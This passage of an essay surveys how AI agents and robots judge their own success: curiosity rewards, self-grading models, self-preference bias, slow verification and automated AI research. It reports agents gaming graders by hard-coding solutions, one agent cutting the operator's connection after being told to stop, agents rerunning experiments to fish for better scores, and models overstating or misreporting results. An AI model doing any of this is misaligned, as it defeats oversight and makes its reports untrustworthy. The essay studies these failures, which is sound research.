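Nobody connected Qwen2.5-VL to the robot, so the claim that perception was the bottleneck at the end remains a good guess. Wang proposes the right test, which is to replace only the part that finds regions, keep everything else fixed, and measure the results on new scenes. A robot with a better shelf finder would probably get further but then fail at the grasp, as happened in the last round in the one fridge scene that got past the shelf-finding step.

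### Three systems that did improve

Three other projects from 2026 also used coding agents to improve robots and reported much better results. None attempted the fridge task, and most of their tasks were shorter, so the comparison can only suggest what the fridge robot lacked.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, worked with real two-armed robots and reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, had agents write robot programs and save successful repairs for later tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, their system averaged 99% on 80 simulated tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO-Pro. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, searched over whole collections of program files. They reached 70% on seven simulated tasks, and 45% on altered versions of tasks that the agents had practised on. All three projects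 put considerable work into the loop around the agent:

| System | What the coding agent could observe | Who or what reset the scene | How it verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Video, robot positions, force estimates, logs | Routines that agents wrote for the robot | Detectors that agents wrote with human feedback, then frozen |
| ASPIRE | Images and results around each call to a robot function | The simulator, or a person for one real task | The simulator's success check, on scenes kept apart from practice |
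| RHO | Program errors, camera views, descriptions of how the scene changed | The simulator | The benchmark's own reward, which agents could not alter |

ENPIRE's detectors show how much care verification can take. The detector for fastened zip ties used two camera views to check that the strap passed through the head, because one view could give false positives. The pin detector combined the camera image with insertion depth and the force on the gripper. An agent developing the zip-tie detector could study its errors on labelled examples, but could not train on them or change how they were scored.

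The reset routines also dealt with the shortage of evidence about late steps. They could start the robot at the hardest part of a task, for instance with a pin already held above its hole, so every attempt produced evidence about that part.

Each trial behind the 99% figure allowed eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded in a little over 40% of them would reach 99%. But the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong, so Xiao and colleagues regard the figure as a measure of recovery as well as precision. All three coding agents they tested could solve a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on real robots.

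They also varied the coding agent's own senses on an easier version of the block-pushing task. An agent that could look at images directly succeeded first, but one with no direct view of them succeeded sooner than one that could ask a separate model to describe them. The agent with no direct view could still read other logs and write code to extract information from the images, so direct sight sped up the work but was not essential.

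ASPIRE gives the clearest example of providing the coding agent with better evidence. In one task, the robot could see a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to approach it. The record of each call showed that the vision software had found the radio, but the route planner had then returned an error because the chosen destination was too close to the table. The agent left the vision and grasping code alone and wrote a routine that tried other directions.

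Adding the software that records these calls raised average success on 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks from 14% to 62%. This increase overstates the value of the extra observations, because the comparison version had to write its programs in one go, without testing and repairing them.

ASPIRE's results also bear on Wang's conclusion that the coding agent was rarely the bottleneck. With the rest of ASPIRE held fixed, success on a set of ten tasks rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% with Opus 5.5, so the agent clearly limited that system. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the fridge robot's code in the later rounds, scored 94% on the same tasks. This fits the idea that the harness and the task held it back in the fridge experiment, though the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

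The other conclusion, that code built around segmentation models cannot handle relations such as "top", seems too broad, because geometric rules can evidently capture some relations if the agent writing them is good enough. ASPIRE's programs also used SAM 3, and with Opus 5.5 they succeeded about 99% of the time on tasks that identify a bowl by its location, such as between a plate and a small dish. However, its agent wrote a separate program for each task, which is easier than writing one skill for every possible phrase, and a bowl on a table is probably easier to locate than a half-hidden shelf.

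RHO's main lesson is that the verifier needs protection from the agents. In early runs, the agents cheated, for instance by writing in solutions for particular trials. When Elmaaroufi and colleagues told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer. The researchers then moved the scoring code and test data out of the agents' reach. The average success rate was 70%, but results varied widely by task, from 100 out of 100 trials at wiping up a spill to one out of 100 at fitting a nut.

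Simulators made much of this easier because a program can reset a simulated scene and look up whether the task succeeded. When ASPIRE's agent solved a Rubik's Cube with a real robot, a person scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes. The robot's software could confirm only that the arms had moved as commanded, so the agent had to judge from camera images whether each turn had worked.

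## Letting the system judge its own success

People wrote the tests for the fridge robot's software and had to keep repairing them. A system that could judge its own success would spare them that work. Methods that attempt this replace each task's criterion with a more general one, such as surprise, another model's evaluation, or agreement among the system's own answers.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

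LeCun's suggestion that a machine could try the actions whose results it is least sure of has a long history. In a common version, the agent's world model predicts the next observation, ô, and the reward is the squared size of its error once the real observation, o, arrives:

r = ‖ô − o‖²

The agent gets a large reward for surprising outcomes, and the reward shrinks as the model learns to predict them, so the agent keeps moving on to something new. Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained an agent this way in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Without any reward from the game, it learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

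But some things never become predictable. Suppose a wall in the agent's world holds a screen of 1,000 pixels, and each turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, so the agent receives a reward of 250 at every step for as long as it watches. If exploring a new room would bring a total reward of 5,000 before the agent had learned its layout, watching the screen would bring more after 20 steps, and the agent would have no reason to look away.

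Pathak's method has a partial defence, because it measures the error on a summary of the image that keeps mainly what the agent's own actions affect, much as Zhang and colleagues later did to keep a robot arm in view. The summary leaves out a screen that flickers by itself. Yuri Burda and colleagues got round this defence in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control. The agent's own actions now caused the unpredictable changes, and the agent learned to reach the end of the maze far more slowly.

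The same study found that curious agents did well at many video games without access to the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is partly because losing a life sends the player back to the start, which is familiar and so offers little curiosity reward. If so, the agents benefited from a criterion that the designers had built into the games.

Another formula rewards learning progress, which is the world model's error before an experience minus its error afterwards. The screen then gives a reward of 250 − 250 = 0, while the room still gives one until the agent has learned it. This solves the problem in principle, but the agent has to estimate both errors, which is hard in a large world where it rarely meets the same situation twice. The formula would also reward the agent for memorizing the pattern of every carpet in the building.

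Engineers therefore usually add curiosity to a task reward instead of replacing it. Even then, the agent can maximize the bonus at the task's expense, as Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. An older safeguard, potential-based shaping, rewards the agent only for changes in a measure of how promising its situation is. An agent that returns to the same situation gains no net bonus, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. A simple curiosity bonus lacks this property because its value depends on what the agent has already seen.

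### A model that sets the tasks and marks them

Curiosity does not determine which outcomes are worth bringing about. A model trained on human text and video has at least some information about that. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used such a model to run an agent's practice in 3D video games. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini model, receives the same picture as a human player and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

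A second Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably manage, such as gathering berries. A third watches the video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, taking into account whether the agent finished and whether it wasted actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. People still helped set the criterion, since the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

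The main test was in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that the team had kept out of the agent's earlier training. The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds of practice it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

These figures come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so they aren't a held-out measure. An agent that had only learned what Gemini scores highly could produce the same curve. A second result is harder to explain that way. After practice on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed people's instructions through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules, not Gemini, determine whether a player has a shelter. This is decent evidence that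 the agent learned real skills, though only in one game.

Practice also carried over to new places. The agent trained on city scenes in worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google model, and often gained 25 points or more. It then improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

Robots can use a judge that learns from demonstrations. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour and colleagues trained a model both to copy human demonstrations and to predict how many steps remained until the task was complete. A frozen copy of the model then acted as the judge while the robot practised. If d is the predicted number of steps remaining, the reward for one move is

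r = d(before) − d(after)

A move that cuts the estimate, d, from 40 steps to 37 earns a reward of 3, and the attempt counts as a success once d falls below a threshold. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the first estimate minus the last, so the robot earns no net reward by going in circles, as with potential-based shaping. It could still earn reward by stopping in a position that the judge incorrectly classifies as the finish.

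Practice improved success with far less robot time than collecting more demonstrations would have needed. Robots that had learned to push blocks also learned through practice to push a banana, which behaves quite differently. Nobody wrote a reward for this practice, but the demonstrations had already shown the model what a finished task looks like.

### Models that write their own exercises

Language models can invent problems as well as solve them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, discusses two systems from 2025 that do both, Absolute Zero and R-Zero.

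In Absolute Zero, a model writes small computer programs and sets itself questions about them, such as what a program will output for a given input. Running the program gives the answer. The model also earns a reward for writing questions that it sometimes gets wrong, since questions it always gets right or always gets wrong teach it nothing. No person supplied any of the problems, but the criterion of success came from the programming language rather than the model.

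R-Zero has no such outside check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is based on

1 − 2|p − ½|

The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a problem agree, and falls to zero when they all do. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests, but the share of the Solver's majority answers that were correct dropped from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The Solver's answers can be split because a problem is hard, because it is unclear, or because the model is guessing, and the Challenger is rewarded in all three cases.

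A worked example shows why training on majority answers should stall. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 55% of the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 30% of the time.

| | At the start | After training on majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 60 problems | 55% | 100% |
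| Accuracy on the 40 problems | 30% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 45% | 60% |

The model gains 15 points and then stops improving, because it now gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem. On the last 40 problems, training has removed right answers that the model used to give. Training with an answer key would have rewarded those answers and could have kept the model improving.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with correct answers. With longer training, its performance suddenly collapsed because it had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. Taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model helped to prevent this, since changes in the model's replies no longer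 affected the answers it was scored against.

Self-grading may also account for less of the early gains than it seems to. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained one of the Qwen models popular in such research and measured its improvement on a mathematics test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, rewarding majority answers raised it by 27.1, and giving random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from habits the model already had, which almost any training would bring out. Random rewards did little for models from other families. A team that sees a gain from self-grading should therefore repeat the training with random grades before crediting the judge. It should also test other skills, since Qu and colleagues' agent got worse at scientific reasoning after training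 on its own examples.

Sometimes the main obstacle is something other than self-assessment. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers ten times and write their own notes on what to do better, but the models learned little from them. When the researchers instead gave the models all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, still well below the expert's 20. With this advice, the models didn't need to judge their past play, so most of the shortfall must have another cause, probably difficulty applying the advice.

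### When the best reward isn't the goal

So far the aim has been to find a reward that matches what people want. For an agent of limited ability, a reward that matches exactly may be the wrong one to learn from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two jobs that a reward usually does at once. It measures how well the agent did, and it guides the agent's learning. They gave the first job to a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h, and searched for the reward function that does the second job best:

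r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)] when the agent learns from r

This is the optimal reward problem. In one simulation, an animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best reward functions also penalized thirst, even though thirst didn't count directly toward fitness. With the penalty, the animal didn't have to discover for itself that drinking allowed it to eat.

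Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that internal rewards make up for an agent's limits. Suppose an agent can plan only two moves ahead and food is five squares away. If it is rewarded only for eating, every plan it can consider scores zero, so it wanders. If it also gets a small reward for a stronger smell of food, it walks straight there. An agent that could plan five moves ahead would gain nothing from the smell reward, because the designer's goal, eating, would be enough to guide it.

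This makes a bottleneck harder to diagnose. If a new reward raises true performance, the old one may have stated the goal well but suited a better planner. The team could then get the same gain by improving the planner. A good reward can also become outdated as the agent improves. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, therefore adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime, in small steps that raise the designer's objective.

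Animals are the usual example of learners that don't need anyone to define success for them. Singh and colleagues point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside its body. A squirrel finds a nut in the forest, but its brain produces the pleasure. Evolution shaped those signals because animals with useful pleasures and pains left more descendants, so the number of descendants serves as F.

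The example is less reassuring than it seems. No one wrote the criterion, but real consequences tested it over an enormous number of lives, a scale no engineering team could match. Even so, the criterion is still a proxy. A taste for sugar helped when ripe fruit was scarce, but it harms people now that sugar is easy to get. A designer who automates the search for a reward, for example with Eureka, still has to choose F.

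### Errors that the judge shares

An obvious worry about all self-judging is that a judge can't correct a mistake it would make itself. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A judge accepts every right answer and catches 70% of the wrong ones. Now suppose instead that half the errors come from false beliefs that the judge shares, and that it catches none of those. Adding more judges, whose other mistakes are independent, gives these results:

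| Judges | Wrong answers left, no shared errors | Wrong answers left, half shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| Very many | 0 | 15 |

Enough judging removes every mistake unless some errors are shared. In that case, 15 mistakes remain no matter how many judges the team adds, and about 18% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Wei argued that judging is often easier than doing, and *SIMA 2* provides good evidence for this. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the games the team used for training, and the smaller Gemini model that the agent is built on completed 3.2%. Yet the scores Gemini gave were good enough to train an agent to play. The judge could review a finished attempt without time pressure, while the agent had to press the right keys in time. Noticing that a campfire is still burning, for example, takes no skill at the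 controls. However, if the agent mistook one building for another, a judge from the same family of models, working from the same pixels, might well make the same mistake.

Letting a system judge its own success works less well when the judge has no new evidence. Liu and colleagues report that models which review their own answers without outside help can fail to improve them or can make them worse, but that reliably identifying the errors can improve the revisions. Searching for facts or running the code gives the judge evidence that the model did not have when it wrote the answer.

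An early example is EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to invent and improve its own rules of thumb. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The program had no way to detect that one rule at the top of its ratings was worthless. Lenat described how that rule rose there by adding its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries.

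### Preferring one's own work

Research is a harder test than campfires because noticing what is wrong with an experiment takes much the same skill as designing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave the models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra misread the results because of the same misunderstanding that spoiled the experiment, so it would have found nothing wrong if it had checked them again with the same assumptions.

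In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is stronger evidence of bias than self-preference alone, since a model's output might actually be the best available. Here people had graded the work by hand and judged the human version better, although the graders were Epoch's own staff applying Epoch's own standards.

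In a similar test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and these agents' write-ups overstated their findings too.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a study of models from the GPT-4 period, had already linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognize it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

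How much self-preference harms a self-improving system depends on what the system compares. Suppose a judge adds 10 points to anything in its own style. Two of the system's attempts worth 60 and 70 then score 70 and 80, so training still favours the better one. But a human solution worth 75 now scores below the attempt worth 70, so the system has no reason to learn from it. A constant bonus like this does little harm when the system practises on its own attempts, but much more when it decides whether to adopt someone else's method or to stop and ask for help. If the bonus is larger for text that is more typical of the model, it harms practice too, because training then makes the model's work more typical.

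Shared errors and self-preference are probably why people still have to define success when research is automated. Anthropic ran an experiment with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that study how weaker models can supervise stronger ones. It found that automating this kind of research is already practical when a program can grade the outcome, but the agents also gamed the measure in ways the company had not expected. Its researchers concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing the evaluations.

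A team can test a self-judging system before training starts. It can collect attempts of known quality from people and unrelated models, mix them with the system's own, and have the system rank them all, first in their original form and then rewritten in one neutral style. If the ranking is correct only when the authors are hidden, the system is favoring its own work, and hiding the authors is an easy fix. If the system still approves its own mistakes, it can't recognize them as mistakes, and the team needs a judge with different evidence, such as a person, a measurement or a program that runs the result.

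## When checking success is slow or expensive

A company testing a heart drug can define success precisely, for example as fewer heart attacks within two years, and hospitals can count the heart attacks. But the company may have to wait two years and spend a great deal of money to learn whether the drug works. Better senses or a better definition of success would not help much. A task like this passes both of the earlier checks, yet a system improves at it slowly because each result takes too long or costs too much to get.

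### Why a task is hard to check

*Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the word "fuzzy" for tasks that are hard to evaluate. It gives two reasons for fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or the goal may be clear but it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. A check can in turn be hard because it is expensive or because nobody can make the necessary observation at all. These difficulties need different repairs:

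| Difficulty | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The check is slow or expensive | Whether a drug prevents heart attacks | Money, faster trials or a reliable early sign |
| People dispute the criterion | Whether a research idea is important | Agreement on what counts, or separate scores for separate values |
| Nobody can observe the outcome | Whether one particular patient would have recovered without the drug | A related question with an observable answer |

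One way to classify a task is to imagine a team with unlimited time and money checking the result. If everyone would accept the team's verdict, the only difficulty is that checking is slow or expensive. If informed people would still argue about whether the result was a success, they disagree about the criterion.

Teams can sometimes replace an outcome that nobody can observe with one that is expensive to measure. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a single patient without the drug, but a trial that compares two large groups can estimate the drug's average effect. This is usually a good exchange because engineers can bring costs down, but they can't settle what people ought to want. AI therefore seems likely to master tasks that are merely expensive to check before it masters tasks where success can't be observed or people disagree about what it should be.

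Research is hard to judge both because careful review takes time and because experts differ over which results matter. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. More time for each review would remove some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

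### How many trials fit in a year

Two of the conditions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* are that a check takes seconds and that many checks can run at once, and a system needs both.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its system succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, it needs about 1,560 trials of each version, or 3,120 in total.

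| Check | Trials a year, one at a time | Time for 3,120 trials, one at a time | Ten rounds of improvement, with each round's trials run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-second test | 31.5 million | 52 minutes | 10 seconds |
| A one-week experiment | 52 | 60 years | 10 weeks |
| A two-year trial | Half a trial | 6,240 years | 20 years |

Running trials side by side makes the one-week experiment usable, but requires 3,120 sets of equipment. At $1,000 a trial, each round costs about $3.1 million. With two-year trials, the team would wait 20 years even if it had unlimited money, because it has to see each round's results before designing the next.

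Large improvements take far fewer trials to detect. A rise from 50% to 70% takes only about 180 trials, or three and a half years if the one-week experiment is run one trial at a time. Slow feedback therefore does the most harm when a system improves through many small steps, which is how reinforcement learning usually works.

Some tasks take even longer to check. Founder Collective, an investment firm, gives the example of venture capital, where investors may wait ten years or more to learn whether an investment was good. It expects AI to remain bad at such tasks for a long time because the training signal comes too late. This seems too pessimistic, since a model can learn from thousands of past investments with known outcomes. But those records come from an older economy and include little about the companies that nobody funded.

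When a check is slow, people usually substitute a faster measure that predicts its result, such as blood pressure for heart attacks. This brings back the problem of proxies. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders had accepted on the software benchmark SWE-bench. A team that finds a bad criterion in its system should therefore ask why somebody chose it. If they chose it because the right check took too long, rewriting the criterion won't solve the problem unless the team can also get better evidence.

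### Agents that do AI research

Checking success in AI research is slower and more expensive than running software tests, but faster and cheaper than running drug trials. A training run can take hours or weeks and cost thousands of dollars, but it usually ends with a score. Several groups have tried having agents do the whole research process, and their results give some idea of which difficulty matters most.

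In Owen and Bye's experiment, the agents had to improve how a model learns after its initial training. The human method they had to match, called SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, or 35% on a generous reading without that adjustment. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

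The criterion was clear here, and the agents could see their scores. Cost probably played a part, because the scores varied by chance and repeated runs are expensive. Both agents exploited that variation by rerunning nearly identical experiments, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its average. Averaging a fixed number of fresh runs would remove this false gain, but those runs cost money too.

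Ability also limited the agents. Newer models had apparently memorized the SDPO paper, and Fable 5 received its text in a separate test, yet none matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. The experiment doesn't show how much more the agents would have achieved with a larger budget, but repeating it with ten times the computing time would help answer that.

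Cost is a less likely explanation for the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

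Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, and both stopped with hours left. Over dozens of revision rounds, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets.

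So the agents had a usable verdict and money left, but used neither well. This suggests that they lacked ability, specifically research judgement. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but Kirgis and colleagues have published what they can of the agents' work so that other experts can judge it. Nearly all the same failures appeared when they repeated the test on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, though two papers are still a small sample.

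Slow feedback might cause a lack of judgement. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that research taste is hard to train because only time and real use reveal which ideas mattered. On this view, an agent can fail today because it lacks ability, but it lacks that ability because its training contained few examples of good and bad research decisions with known results.

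Research with fast feedback provides a useful comparison. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents improved a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model, and beat a human baseline. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also gave models a research task with fast feedback and a clear measure to improve. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques all resembled existing ones. Models also differed at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results, so fast feedback did not make up for a weaker model. But a single measure may favour small adjustments over new ideas, so these results don't rule out slow feedback as a cause of poor judgement.

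When agents choose their own research questions, the success criterion is a large part of the difficulty, because there is no agreed measure of whether a question is worth asking. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and scored them low on novelty and generality. These ratings are uncertain because nobody had compared the AI reviewers' decisions with human ones.

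### What the companies' own figures show

The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes estimates of how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

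Fast feedback doesn't obviously explain this gap, because an engineer can quickly test much of the second kind of code by timing it and comparing its outputs with the old version's. Writing that code may take more skill than noticing a fault. The tasks might also differ in length or in how much the agent needs to know about the company's systems. The two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

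The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Part of this rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, rather than from better agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the researchers still criticized the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents' judgement may therefore be improving. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

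The Rundown AI also describes METR's assessment of Anthropic. On clearly defined tasks, the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the gain may not carry over to research with unclear goals. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

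The proofs of 2026 and the two papers that the graders rejected suggest that AI is much better at tasks with a clear check than at open-ended ones. Benchmarks may hide some of this gap because, as Hong and colleagues note, they often include only work that is easy to grade. But a task can be open-ended because checking it is expensive, because its criteria are disputed, or because it needs better judgement, and a team can't tell from the gap alone which of these problems to work on.

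### When checking sets the pace

Even where agents do good work, the time they save is limited by the parts of a project that they don't speed up. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for writing code and two for waiting on an experiment. If writing the code becomes ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even with instant coding it takes two weeks, so faster coding alone can't make the project more than five times faster. Only a faster experiment could then shorten it further.

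Lambert uses the law mainly to argue that adding agents brings diminishing returns. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day to give agents. He also points out that good researchers balance many measures, whereas agents do best at improving a single one. He expects progress to continue but to be closer to linear than explosive. His argument depends on people continuing to supervise the work and allocate resources, which the companies hope to change.

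Economists describe a similar limit outside research. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports a model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge. Suppose a company's expert can check ten designs a day and one in five is good. The company gets two good designs a day whether its AI agents produce a hundred or ten thousand. To get more, it needs a cheaper way to check designs, or at least a filter so that more of the designs the expert sees are good. Catalini and his colleagues warn that a second AI system used for checking may share the first one's errors. They also worry that AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to check, which would make experts scarcer.

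### The argument from missing practice

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that a lack of practice will prevent automated AI research from quickly producing systems that are good at everything. His argument has these steps:

1. A system can't become good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies lack the records that their models would need for practice.
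3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulation doesn't help either, because the designers can't tell whether a simulation of a poorly understood task is right.
5. The missing records will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time.

Coding is an exception because programmers have left a record of the work itself. For most jobs, Reed says, people have left only descriptions and advice, so training on them is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. An isolated group of AI researchers would keep raising its own test scores without getting much better at the real tasks. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

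Reed calls all of this a shortage of "signal", but the term covers three different problems. Missing records of how people do a job are a lack of observations. Not knowing whether a simulated negotiation went well is a problem with the success criterion. Waiting to see how customers react to a product is a delay. A company could partly solve the first problem by recording its staff at work, but it would still have to wait just as long for customers' reactions.

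Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who expects AI to overcome these shortages quickly.

**Synthetic data and simulation.** AI systems already write and check their own exercises in mathematics and programming, and companies build practice environments for other tasks. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* reports that a copied website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a total of several million dollars, a small sum for an AI company. A copy of a food-delivery site can show whether an agent placed the right order, but it can't show whether customers would like a new kind of restaurant. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, told Transformer that expert knowledge limits how fast the company can work,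 and that rushing produces "slop".

**Learning from fewer examples.** A teenager learns to drive with roughly 20 hours of practice, far less than self-driving cars have needed, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently. Reed correctly answers that no learner, however efficient, can extract information from records that don't exist, but an efficient learner would need far less time in the real world to create them. The 20 hours understate the practice involved, however, because the teenager has already spent many years learning how objects and people move.

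An AI system that could quickly learn law, computer games and drug prediction would probably have found a general method of learning, and might need only a few real-world examples to learn physical work. Others doubt that a method developed on digital tasks would work as well elsewhere.

Recent results give Davidson's side some support. Earlier models learned little from ten games of Earthborne Rangers, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially in as many games. This weakens one of Reed's examples, since he used board games to show that models can write good advice without being able to play well. It is less relevant to his harder cases, because a card game has fixed rules and a clear result after each session. A better test would have the same models practise a job whose results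 take months to appear.

### Laboratories run by machines

Automated laboratories are another reply to Reed, because they produce new observations of the physical world instead of simulating it. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory, searching for a better catalyst to make hydrogen from water using light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, with a program choosing each batch from the earlier results, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The robot made the trials faster, but the criterion and the observations were already good because an instrument measured the hydrogen.

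In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Automation increased the number of trials per round much more than the number of times the model could learn from results and try again.

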